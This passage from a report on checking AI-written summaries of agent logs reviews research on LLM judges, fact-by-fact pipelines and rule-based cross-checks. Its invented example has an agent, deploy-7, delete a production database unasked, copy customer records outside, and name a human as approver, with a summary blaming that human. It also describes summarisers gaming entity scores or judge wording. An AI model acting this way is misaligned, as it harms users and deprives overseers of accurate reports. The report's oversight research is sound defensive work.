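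Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier text. The model gives every token a numerical label called a key and finds relevant tokens by matching their keys. A removed line has no tokens, and so no keys to match. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 0.669 to 0.833 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.402 to 0.621. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker at each gap would help any reader. The markers also can't serve as a remedy, because anyone able to place them would already know what was missing.

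The models generally did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an overseer whose summary may lack a single important fact. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do much better, but there seem to be no published scores for them.

### Building notes with a known omission

A summary rephrases its source and rightly leaves most of it out, so finding a harmful omission is harder than finding a deleted line. Fox and colleagues tested judges on this task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes and the transcripts of simulated consultations.

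They needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Public collections pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but a model that audited 98 of these notes found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The audit was strict, and some of the notes were short by design, but they clearly could not serve as an answer key. So the researchers built their own:

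1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three model critics checked the list.
2. A model corrected the existing note until it agreed with the transcript and the list.
3. A model found every place where the corrected note stated a chosen fact, and a model from another family checked the locations.
4. Software deleted the fact, either everywhere or only in its main location, sometimes with a model tidying the grammar. Models from two families then checked the result.

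For consultations that already had human-written fact lists, the extraction step found 646 of the 650 listed facts. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202.

Removing a fact completely was difficult. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the checks, most often because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts the researchers mapped appeared in more than one place.

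Two successive models from one family graded how much each omission mattered without written criteria, and their kappa was only 0.18 on 171 details. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached 0.66 on 683 details. Both the graders and most of the details had changed, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. In a harder test that again used matched details, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, which is probably a fairer measure of the rubric's effect.

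*One note in three* uses a rubric to grade errors as critical, supporting or peripheral. An outside clinician applied it to 12 findings without seeing the existing grades, gave 9 of them the same grade, and was one grade off on the other 3.

### Eight judges that miss omissions

The researchers tested eight judges, covering every combination of three choices. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone or faithfulness and completeness, gave either a yes/no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and gave its verdict either once or eight times. The main measure was paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its clean copy, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows four of the eight judges, and its last two columns give the results for omissions when a judge saw one note at a time.

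| Judge | Pairs: added or altered content | Pairs: omissions | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight judges, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The omission scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because an overseer never has a clean copy to compare with. On single notes, no judge flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than clean ones at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. The judges that flagged about 40% of the omissions also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

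The gap is unlikely to come from how the researchers made the notes. They took all the added and altered statements from an earlier version of the benchmark, but the gap grew slightly when they counted only newly built omissions. The best judge also did well on errors that physicians had labelled in an unrelated collection, with a paired discrimination of 0.827, though there is no similar outside check for omissions. Physicians in the planted-error study missed omissions about as often as other errors, so the gap may be specific to models.

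Nearly all the main results come from one model in the GPT family. When the researchers repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, it scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content, and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. With one of these designs, Gemini caught about 20% of single notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate below 4%, far better than the GPT model. But the GPT model ran with its reasoning switched off, which was not possible with Gemini, so either the model or the reasoning could explain the difference.

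### Facts stated twice and removed once

The best judge's paired discrimination was 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, 0.607 when a fragment survived, and 0.526 when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. For example, a clinical note might record an allergy in both the patient's history and the treatment plan. If the entry in the history disappears, a judge that looks for the allergy will still find it in the plan and has no reason to flag the note.

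In 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a reader who went only to the relevant section would miss it. Whether such cases count as omissions is debatable, since a careful reader can still find the fact.

A summary of an agent log could have the same problem. Suppose its list of deletions leaves out orders-prod-2, but a later section on follow-up says "restore orders-prod-2". A search for the name would find it, and a judge would probably pass the summary. An overseer who read only the deletions would not learn that a production database was gone. Fox and colleagues propose scoring each section separately, but have not tested it. Separate scoring would be easy for a log summary with fixed fields, because a program could check that orders-prod-2 is in the field for deleted databases.

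### Better instructions barely help

The researchers next tried changing the prompt of a judge that their company uses in its own products. The original prompt said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered the detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions.

They also used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a model rewrite it based on descriptions of the mistakes, and keeps versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to select it, then scored 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. An organisation that tunes a judge on a few dozen of its own logs could easily see a gain that doesn't carry over to new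 logs, so it should keep some aside for a final test.

More basically, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that tuning a judge through calibration can make it apply its criteria more consistently but cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

What did help was replacing the open question with many closed ones. A judge asked whether anything is missing has nothing specific to look for. A judge asked whether the note records an allergy to a named drug can search for it. The researchers' pipeline works as follows:

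1. One model reads the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note cannot influence the list.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model reads the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. For each fact marked absent, a model looks again. If it finds the fact, it has to quote the words from the note, and a program confirms that the quotation is there.
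5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The table applies this kind of check to four facts from the invented log.

| Fact in the log | Does Summary A state it? | Does Summary B state it? |
|---|---|---|
| M. Osei asked deploy-7 to delete orders-test-1 and orders-test-2 | Partly; no names | No |
| deploy-7 deleted orders-prod-2 | No | No; it blames M. Osei |
| deploy-7 copied 4,180 customer records to ext-share-09 | No | No; it blames M. Osei |
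| deploy-7 listed M. Osei as approver in INC-5521 | No | No; it says deploy-7 approved |

Both summaries fail, and the overseer can see from the missing facts what to look up. The list of facts to check has to include the actor, or Summary B would pass.

The way the pipeline combines its verdicts on individual facts in the last step affects how many omissions it catches. An average over all the facts, like weighted recall, barely changes when one of about 38 is missing. In the researchers' test, clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. With the same verdicts and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), drawing on other research, similarly argues that a safety-critical omission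 should cap a completeness score, however many minor items the text covers.

The list also has to be selective. The researchers tested a simpler method in the style of RAGAS, a widely used evaluation library. It listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any of them was not fully included. Real notes never include that much, so it flagged 98.7% of the clean ones. Its underlying coverage score still had a paired discrimination of 0.817 on omissions, better than any judge that rated the note as a whole. With a threshold set afterwards, the score caught 20.9% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 10.0%.

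### The pipeline and the evolved prompt

An early GEPA run produced a prompt that uses a similar method. It tells the judge to mentally list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Without reasoning, the judge had no room to do this, and the prompt performed poorly. With reasoning, the judge almost always scored clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note with a lower score. The figures for this prompt are majority verdicts over three runs.

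| | Pipeline | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Flagged when the fact survived elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

If 100 of 1,000 summaries had an omission, the pipeline would flag about 25 of them, along with 24 summaries that had none. The evolved prompt would flag about 37, along with 56 that had none. The false-alarm rates are based on only 3 and 7 false alarms among 112 notes without omissions, so the difference between them is uncertain. The pipeline costs about $0.14 per note when it can reuse one list of facts for several notes on the same consultation.

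The pipeline's flags are quicker to act on than a judge's score. An overseer told that the summary never mentions orders-prod-2 can check that in seconds, but one given only a score of 9 has to reread the log. The evolved prompt also includes an instruction to list the omissions the judge finds, but the researchers' rule for flagging a note uses only the score.

The evolved prompt is much better than the pipeline at noticing added or altered statements, with a paired discrimination of 0.978 compared with 0.661 for the pipeline's coverage score. The coverage score is lower because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. Anyone using the pipeline therefore needs a separate check for faithfulness.

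### How much reasoning helps

Fox and colleagues ran the eight judges without reasoning and limited their output to 1,024 tokens to match the budgets of real evaluation systems. Many current judges do reason, so the researchers repeated some tests with reasoning on. The table gives paired discrimination on 131 omissions that GEPA had never used.

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
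| Plain prompt, one overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Plain prompt plus the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Best hand-written prompt, with examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Evolved prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |

A simpler pipeline, which gives a verdict on each fact but has no grading step, scored 0.786 without reasoning. So the list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement over the plain prompt, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. Reasoning helped some prompts and hardly affected others. It made no difference for facts that survived elsewhere in the note, where results stayed close to chance.

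With reasoning, the plain prompt did as well as the evolved one on this measure. The researchers did not test whether the plain prompt with reasoning would also give clean notes a perfect score, which would allow the same simple flagging rule. If it did, there would be much less reason to use the evolved prompt.

### Results on real notes

The researchers also ran both methods on 261 of the AI scribes' notes from *One note in three*. The model reviewers had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174. With the rules from the benchmark, the pipeline caught 51.7% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 22.4%, and the evolved prompt caught 85.1% with a false-alarm rate of 44.2%. Real notes leave out more than the benchmark's clean notes do. Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions, because the reviewers had dismissed most suspected omissions.

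With a new threshold, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight original judges, with its old threshold, caught 29.9% at a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The evolved prompt was therefore still better on real notes, but by much less than on the benchmark. The researchers did not recalibrate the pipeline. It flagged a note with a confirmed omission in 45 cases and named the right fact in 34 of them, according to a word-matching program.

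These results need replication by people with less at stake. The researchers work for Composo, which makes evaluation tools, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. It also resembles the procedure they used to build the benchmark, which could give it an advantage, although the RAGAS-style recipe, using different prompts, did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician who co-authored the paper sided with the pipeline in all ten cases where it disagreed with the best original judge. The same physician, grading blind, agreed with the pipeline's "critical" label for only one of ten facts, and for six after reconsidering. The researchers have released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the judgements, so others can check the work.

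### Independent evidence from medical chatbots

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a different task. They asked three models whether chatbot answers to medical questions left out anything the patient needed to know. The models' AUROCs against clinicians' judgements ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

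Adding examples to the prompt made the judges flag many more answers but usually did little to help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 24.6% of pairs, according to another model's assessment. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician cited a missing warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen, while the judge cited a missing list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. An AI monitor with this problem might correctly reject a summary but send the overseer to look for the wrong omission.

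DeLucia and colleagues also tested checklists, and the results depended heavily on who wrote them. When a model wrote the checklist for each question, the AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.51. Checklists written by clinicians gave 0.85 to 0.93, but the researchers discount this result because the same checklists had determined which answers counted as complete. A chatbot's answer has no source document, so the model had to predict what a clinician would want included. A log does record the facts, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

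### Weighing omissions by what else the summary says

Listing facts and checking each one goes back at least to 2023, when *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues) applied the method to summaries of what patients told their doctors. GPT-4 scored the importance of each fully or partly missing fact as 1, 0.5 or 0.1, based on a simulated diagnosis.

Importance alone would undervalue a fact that is the only sign of an unlikely disease. So the model also groups facts that support or refute a diagnosis for the same underlying reason, and each fact in a group of n gets a uniqueness score of 1/n. The total for a summary is

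Σ max(importance of f, uniqueness scores of f),

where the sum runs over every missing fact f. If a patient has both pain and swelling at a joint, either suggests inflammation, so each has a uniqueness score of 0.5. A trip to Vermont would normally get 0.1 for importance, but if it were the only evidence for Lyme disease, it would count as 1.

This could help when two facts each justify the same verdict, since omitting one of them wouldn't change a simulated decision. In the invented log, the copied records are the only evidence of a data leak, so a uniqueness score would give them full weight even though the deletion alone justifies suspending deploy-7. But the method depends on the model generating the right possibilities. If a leak isn't among them, the records get no credit as evidence of one.

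### Choosing how many omissions to risk

Most checks leave the user to guess at a threshold. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set it from a target for missed omissions. GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence for importance and for how fully the summary covers it, five times each. The system shows the reviewer every sentence whose average importance is at least τ and whose average non-coverage is at least γ. For each document, the loss is the share of true omissions that stay hidden:

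loss = (true omissions not shown) / (all true omissions).

The researchers tried pairs of thresholds, one for importance and one for coverage, on documents with known omissions. They tested the pairs in an order fixed beforehand and used statistical tests to certify those that kept the average loss below 15% with 95% confidence. From the certified pairs, they chose the one that showed reviewers the fewest sentences. They had to test both thresholds together, because the average loss rose to between 19% and 50% when they set the importance threshold alone and added a standard coverage threshold afterwards.

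On five kinds of medical text, CARE found 89% to 92% of the omissions, but this is not comparable with the pipeline's 24.6% because CARE puts no limit on how much it shows reviewers. It showed them 26% of the sentences in short radiology reports and 62% to 72% in the three collections of longer documents. An overseer using it would have to read most of a long log, which defeats the purpose of summarising it. OmitEHR instead caps the number of sentences it considers, but does not control how many omissions it misses.

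The guarantee covers only the average share of omissions across documents, and at least one omission stayed hidden in 56% to 94% of the long documents. GPT-5 labelled the omissions, using a human-written summary as a guide. The guarantee holds only if new documents resemble those used to set the thresholds, so a team would need to recalibrate for each new kind of agent or task.

Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews. Without it, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With it, they or CARE highlighted 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. However, when a model relabelled the summaries the clinicians had edited, omissions had fallen by a similar amount with and without CARE, so showing reviewers more omissions may not lead them to fix more.

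### Where the list comes from in an agent log

No published test seems to have applied these methods to agent logs. The hardest part would be listing the important facts. The extraction step found nearly all the facts in transcripts of short consultations, but a model that makes this list from a million-token log is itself summarising, so it can omit the same line as the summariser.

A program can build much of the list instead, by turning the log's structured fields into statements such as "deploy-7 deleted orders-prod-2". A model then only has to extract what users asked for or ruled out in ordinary language, and judge whether the summary states each item. The judging step uses only the list and the summary, so the compute it needs doesn't grow with the length of the log.

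## Combining the checks before an overseer reads the summary

A rule-based cross-check would catch the wrong ticket number in Summary A but pass Summary B. A model-based judge could catch the false accusation in Summary B, but judges often miss omissions like those in Summary A. An organisation therefore needs both checks, and a plan for what to do when either finds a fault.

### Which check catches which error

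| Error | Rule-based cross-check | Basis | Model-based judge | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped identifier | Catches nearly all, if the required list is right | Argument | Often misses it | Measured on missing facts in clinical notes (0.50–0.63) |
| Lost reason or qualifier | Often misses it if the key words survive | Measured on instructions for AI agents (28% of the rules that passed were weaker) | Often misses it, but does better checking fact by fact | Measured on missing facts in clinical notes (0.50–0.63, or 0.79 fact by fact) |
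| Invented entity | Catches most | Measured on news (92.9% accuracy) | Catches most | Measured on clinical notes (0.79–0.94) |
| Misattributed entity | Passes it if it compares only names | Argument | Catches some | Measured on conversations (71–73% balanced accuracy for a wrong speaker) |
| Wrong number | Catches it if a log field gives the right value | Argument | Probably catches most | Argument; measured only together with other altered content |

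The scores for clinical notes come from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* and measure paired discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. No figures in the table come from summaries of AI logs.

Rules should catch dropped identifiers because a program can check whether a summary contains an exact string such as INC-5521, but no measured rate confirms this. The check fails mainly when the list of required identifiers is incomplete.

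### Direct comparisons

No published study seems to have tested rule-based and language-model checks on the same errors in summaries of AI logs. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) compares them on 27 defects planted in medical manuscripts. The rules found all 27 and the language model found 11. The model found two of the 14 defects of style and generated code, and nine of the other 13. The comparison favours the rules, because each rule targeted a particular kind of defect, while the model was only asked to list every problem.

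Rules lose this advantage when they can't extract the value reliably. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compares a rule-based verifier with a model-based judge and two methods that look for disagreement among a model's repeated answers. The verifier found the most errors wherever its extraction worked well. But on formation energies, a property of chemical compounds, it found only 31% of the errors, while one of the disagreement methods found 67%. Values should be easier to extract from a log with labelled fields than from a paragraph of chemistry.

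### An exact match that overrides the judge

*FINCRITICALED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) combined a rule and a judge to test how well 13 systems turn images of financial pages into text. Annotators had marked 9,481 facts on 859 pages, including numbers, dates, monetary units and company names. Even a missing pair of parentheses matters, because accountants use them to mark negative numbers. A system that turns "(1,200)" into "1,200" has changed a loss into a gain.

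The check has three stages:

1. A program extracts the marked facts from the correct text, each with up to 40 characters of context on either side.
2. GPT-4o compares the correct text with the system's output and decides whether each fact is there and matches exactly.
3. A program makes its own comparison after normalising the text. If the fact matches exactly, it counts as correct whatever GPT-4o decided.

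The override prevents the judge from wrongly rejecting a correct value, but also from rejecting a correct value in the wrong place. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to use the context only to choose between several occurrences of a value, and not to treat an exact match as wrong because its surroundings differ. A figure that had moved to another company's row could therefore count as correct, even though the researchers' definition of a correct fact requires an equivalent context and the right attribution.

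He and colleagues compared the judge with a human expert on 45 outputs, 15 from each of three systems. The judge and the expert agreed on every fact in about 95% of documents. This comparison followed three rounds of changes to the prompt and to the processing of the judge's output, so the figure may be too high if the same 45 outputs guided those changes. There seems to be no published comparison of the judge with and without the override, so readers can't tell how much the override contributed.

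The benchmark shows why a program should compare separate facts instead of whole texts. Qwen3.5 had slightly more word overlap with the correct pages than Llama 4 Maverick (98.12% against 98.00%), but it preserved fewer of the marked facts (89.70% against 96.92%).

This override would be dangerous for summaries. All seven required entities in Summary B match the log exactly, so the program would mark them all correct even if the judge had noticed that M. Osei deleted nothing. The program should use an exact match only to decide whether a name is present, and the judge should still be able to reject what the summary says about it.

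*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, takes a safer approach by passing an agent's conduct only if the rules and the judge both pass it. The judge also lists separate findings, and any failed finding fails the agent, even if the judge's overall verdict is a pass.

When every listed finding passes but the overall verdict is a fail, *CXBench* changes the verdict to a pass. An overseer should instead keep the fail as a reason to look at the log, because Saunders and colleagues found that models could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to identify the flaw.

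### A name lookup and a model reading the same summary

*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) examined AI agents that keep a store of long-term records about a user. Some records go out of date, such as a planned hike that the user later cancels. The study examined whether a reader could tell, from only a summary of the store, that it held an outdated record relevant to a question. The summary gave the number of records in each state and the names of their attributes, such as "hiking_preference", but not the values.

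One reader was GPT-4.1 mini, which gave a probability for each question. The other was a lookup that compared the question with each name on the summary's list of replaced information and returned the highest similarity. On a store called Graphiti, with 323 questions, 47 of which involved an outdated record, the lookup had an AUROC of 0.678 and GPT-4.1 mini had 0.577. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.01 to 0.21.

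This is weak evidence that rules beat models in general. The lookup used a small language encoder to judge similarity instead of matching exact strings. On another store, the lookup and the model nearly tied, scoring 0.586 and 0.596. When the researchers padded the lists of replaced information to 60 names, the lookup's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, beat it by 0.13 to 0.14. The stores also held records about 40 invented people.

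A long list of names is less of a problem for an exact identifier search, because extra names don't make INC-5521 harder to find. But no reader can recover a name that is missing from the summary. When Mullick and Tüzün removed the relevant names from an accurate summary, the model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.50 and the lookup's score fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

Adding original records to the summary raised GPT-4.1 mini's score. It scored 0.577 with Graphiti's summary alone, 0.685 with five retrieved records alone (labelled as current or outdated), and 0.774 with both. This supports giving an overseer some of the original log lines along with the summary, although the experiment did not test whether better judgements led to better answers.

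### The order of checks

The procedure below uses each check where the evidence for it is strongest. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on agent logs.

1. Before anyone reads the summary, a program builds the required list from the log, with each entity's role. A model adds what users authorised or ruled out in ordinary language.
2. The program looks up every entity in the summary in the log, and every required entity in the summary.
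3. A judge checks the summary's claims against the log, and checks whether the summary states each required fact. It looks at who acted, what they did, and any reason or condition.
4. If either check finds a fault, the summariser receives the specific faults with the relevant log entries and rewrites the summary once. Both checks then run again on the whole text.
5. If a required fact is still missing, the program attaches its log entry word for word.
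6. If the summary still contradicts the log, or the judge fails it without giving a reason, a person reads the source.

The cross-check comes first because it takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. It also supplies the correct value for a repair. In the chemistry comparison, only the rule-based verifier returned a reference value to replace the wrong one.

Some filters take even less compute, but they add little when the log is available, because a program can search the log for the words in a name. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes using the rarity of words to pick out suspicious names. In a test on 500 news summaries, this reached an AUROC of only 0.622 at finding named entities with none of their content words in the article.

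Strict matching can send the judge many false alarms if the program treats every difference as an error. In *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026), a model extracted subjects from one report, and strict patterns flagged 65.2% of them as hallucinated. Most were real names in a different form, and the figure fell to 1.6% when a judge reviewed the failures. *LeMat-Synth* (2025) reports a similar benefit for chemical names, where a model roughly doubled the number of pairs that string matching had linked.

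A judge may therefore clear "Mr Osei" as a form of M. Osei, but it should not be able to clear INC-5512, because a wrong identifier has no harmless explanation. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) divides the checks similarly for medical device reports, using patterns for dates, numbers and identifiers and a model for complex statements. It gives the pattern-checked items more weight in the final score because their verdicts are more certain. For oversight, weights should reflect importance instead. The reason deploy-7 deleted a production database is hard to check by rule, but it may matter more than an easily checked ticket number.

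The judge has to run even when the cross-check finds nothing, which can mean more false alarms. In *AgentTrust* (2026), which screens agents' actions, adding a judge to the rules cut the share of risky actions missed from 6.4% to 0.3% but raised false alarms from 2.1% to 4.8%. A pilot that ran the judge only when the rules returned a warning or flagged an action for review kept about 80% of the gain with about 30% of the extra false alarms. That approach would not suit summaries, because the cross-check passes Summary B without flagging anything.

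Repair should happen only once, because each new attempt gives a false summary another chance to pass. Suppose a judge misses a wrong actor 29% of the time, and the summariser makes the mistake in every version. If the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is about 50% with two versions and 97% with ten.

*Beyond Similarity* describes a comparable limit for a system that extracts rules from documents. The system runs extraction again on passages that no rule covers, then logs any that are still uncovered and leaves them out of the final rules. An overseer, by contrast, needs the facts that the summariser failed to include, so these should be attached to the summary.

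The organisation should also keep the first version and a list of its faults. If the agent wrote the summary itself, a violation it left out is evidence about the agent, and correcting the summary without keeping the original would hide that evidence. When a case reaches the last step, the person should read the log entries before the summary, since the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were swayed by wrong suggestions even with the image in front of them.

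### Summaries A and B

Summary A fails the cross-check because it includes INC-5512, which is not in the log, and omits six of the seven required entities. The claim that deploy-7 deleted two databases passes because the number is right. The judge should reject the claim that M. Osei requested both deletions, since Osei never asked for orders-prod-2 to be deleted.

The summariser then receives these faults and the log entries, and might write: "M. Osei asked deploy-7 to delete orders-test-1 and orders-test-2. deploy-7 deleted orders-test-1, could not find orders-test-2, and deleted orders-prod-2 without being asked. It copied 4,180 customer records to ext-share-09, then opened ticket INC-5521, listing M. Osei as approver." This version passes the cross-check and should pass the judge. If the rewrite had still left out orders-prod-2, the program would have attached the 02:16 entry.

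Summary B passes the cross-check in both directions, but a judge that works claim by claim should reject all five of its claims. If the judge does reject them, the summariser gets the log entries with the correct actors and rewrites the summary. If the second version still names M. Osei as the culprit, a person reads the log.

Only the judge can stop Summary B from reaching the overseer, and judges miss many cases where a summary names the wrong speaker. It would help if the summariser also filled in a table of actors, actions and targets for the program to compare with the log fields. Before suspending somebody's account, an overseer can also open the log entry for the act, which takes seconds.

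### How many flags are right

Most summaries are probably sound, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones. If a share p of summaries is flawed, and a check has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of its flags that are right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose 5% of 10,000 summaries lack a decisive fact. The table applies the rates that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports for two methods on clinical notes. The first method is a single prompt that tells a reasoning judge to list the facts and check each one. The second is a pipeline that does this in separate steps.

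| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 36.9% | 24.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Flawed summaries flagged, of 500 | 185 | 123 |
| Sound summaries flagged, of 9,500 | 589 | 257 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 32% |
| Share of unflagged summaries that are flawed | 3.4% | 3.9% |

Overseers will find summaries that lack a decisive fact at a much higher rate by reading flagged summaries than by reading a random sample, where the rate is only 5%. But the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that a summary is sound, since it lowers the chance of a missing decisive fact only from 5% to between 3% and 4%.

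The single prompt finds about 62 more flawed summaries than the pipeline, but it also raises about 330 more false alarms, and its flags don't identify the missing fact. At the measured costs per note, running the prompt on 10,000 summaries would cost about $460, compared with about $4,500 for the pipeline. Long logs would cost more.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how many summaries are flawed. If 1% of summaries lack a decisive fact, 6% of the single prompt's flags and 8% of the pipeline's are right. If 20% do, 60% of the single prompt's flags and 69% of the pipeline's are right. If a cross-check and repair halve the share of flawed summaries from 5% to 2.5% before the judge runs, the share of the single prompt's flags that are right falls from 24% to 13%, although the judge itself is no worse.

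These calculations depend on uncertain rates. The 95% interval for the pipeline's false-alarm rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%, and across that interval the share of its flags that are correct falls from 59% to 15%. Detection was better for omissions graded critical, which are closer to decisive facts. The single prompt detected 58.9% of these and the pipeline 39.7%. At those rates, 33% of the single prompt's flags and 44% of the pipeline's would be correct.

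On real notes, both methods raised far more false alarms. If 5% of summaries were flawed, then at the rates measured on those notes with the original flagging rules, 11% of the pipeline's flags and 9% of the other method's would be right. An organisation therefore has to measure both rates on its own logs before deciding how many people it needs to read the flags.

Neither method can be adjusted to strike a better balance between detection and false alarms. Raising the single prompt's flagging threshold by one step cut detection to 14.3%, with a 0.9% false alarm rate. Letting the pipeline flag less serious omissions raised detection to 59.0%, but it then flagged 35.7% of clean notes.

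Running both methods would catch a little more than the single prompt alone. The single prompt flagged at least one flawed note in 77 of 112 consultations, the pipeline did so in 59, and one or both did so in 84. If the two methods had flagged consultations independently, together they would have covered about 95. Some consultations were probably harder for both methods or had fewer flawed notes to catch.

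### Summaries of summaries

Each level of summarising can lose entities that the level below kept. If every level independently keeps an entity with probability 0.9, two levels keep it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and three with probability 0.73. A program that compares the second-level summary only with the first-level summary would report a loss of 10%, although the loss from the original text is 19%.

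Invented details get through in the same way. If a second-level summary repeats the invented INC-5512 from Summary A, a program that checks it against Summary A will find the number there and pass it. The program should therefore check a summary of summaries against the original logs.

Independence between levels is only a convenient assumption. The real loss could be smaller, because an entity that stands out may survive every level, or much larger, because higher levels often compress more. In Anthropic's system, a usage summary can cover several hundred interactions. Sumers and colleagues reported quality ratings only for the first level, and there seem to be no published figures for how many names or identifiers survive each level.

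The agent-memory study gives an idea of how much the first level can lose. For 34 of the questions, the outdated record was of a kind that Graphiti can mark. Graphiti marked the record as outdated in 13 cases and kept it as current in 10. In the other 11, it never stored the information, so nobody reading its summary could have found it.

A usage summary also can't name everything that mattered in each interaction. With 300 interactions and seven required entities in each, it would have to include 2,100. The decision test has to be applied again, this time to the decision whether to investigate the user, and most of those entities will no longer be required. A program can copy the few that are, with their log lines, directly from the original log to the overseer, so that no intermediate summary can drop them.

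A program needs little compute to look up entities in 300 logs, but a judge reading them all would have to process about nine million tokens if each log is 30,000 tokens long. The judge could instead read the interactions that the usage summary cites and a random sample of the rest, as Anthropic's reviewers do. Unlike those reviewers, the judge should also do this for summaries that look harmless.

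### Training against the check

Summarisers trained to raise entity scores might list names without saying what happened. For example, a model could write, "This session involved M. Osei, orders-test-1, orders-test-2, orders-prod-2, 4,180, ext-share-09 and INC-5521." Source precision and weighted recall would both be 1, because every name is in the log and every required entity is in the summary, but the overseer would learn nothing about the deletion or the copying.

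Nobody seems to have tested this on a summariser for agent logs, but Akani and colleagues selected news summaries by such a score and found a similar effect. The share of summaries with an unmatched name fell by more than half, but the correct use of names improved much less.

If the summariser isn't also trained against the judge, the judge would reject a bare list because it doesn't state who deleted what. If the summariser is trained against the judge, it may learn wording that the judge accepts, such as "deploy-7 handled orders-prod-2", which is worse than a bare list because it reads like an explanation. Dai and colleagues' experiment with agent records shows how easily a model can exploit a check whose rules are available to it.

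It is safer to keep the checks out of training and use them only to decide which summaries reach the overseer. This reduces the pressure to satisfy the checks but doesn't remove it, because a developer who compares ten summarisers and keeps the one with the highest pass rate is also selecting for text that passes. A second set of tests, not used in that choice, can show whether the chosen summariser keeps the details overseers need or is only better at passing the checks. Tuning the judge also requires separate test data. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one automatically rewritten prompt wrongly flagged 9.1% of clean notes (2 of 22) during development and 21.9% of clean notes it had not been tuned on.

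Another option is to stop rewarding the summariser for listing entities. If a program copies the required entities into a separate table, the summary no longer needs credit for naming them, and its score can depend on whether the prose states each fact correctly.

The most direct test is whether overseers make the right decision. An organisation can plant violations in test logs, give overseers only the summaries, and count how often they investigate the right agent and open the right record. This takes far more staff time than an entity score, so it is better suited to periodic use than to routine checking. But a summariser can't pass by listing names unless the list is enough for the overseer to act on.
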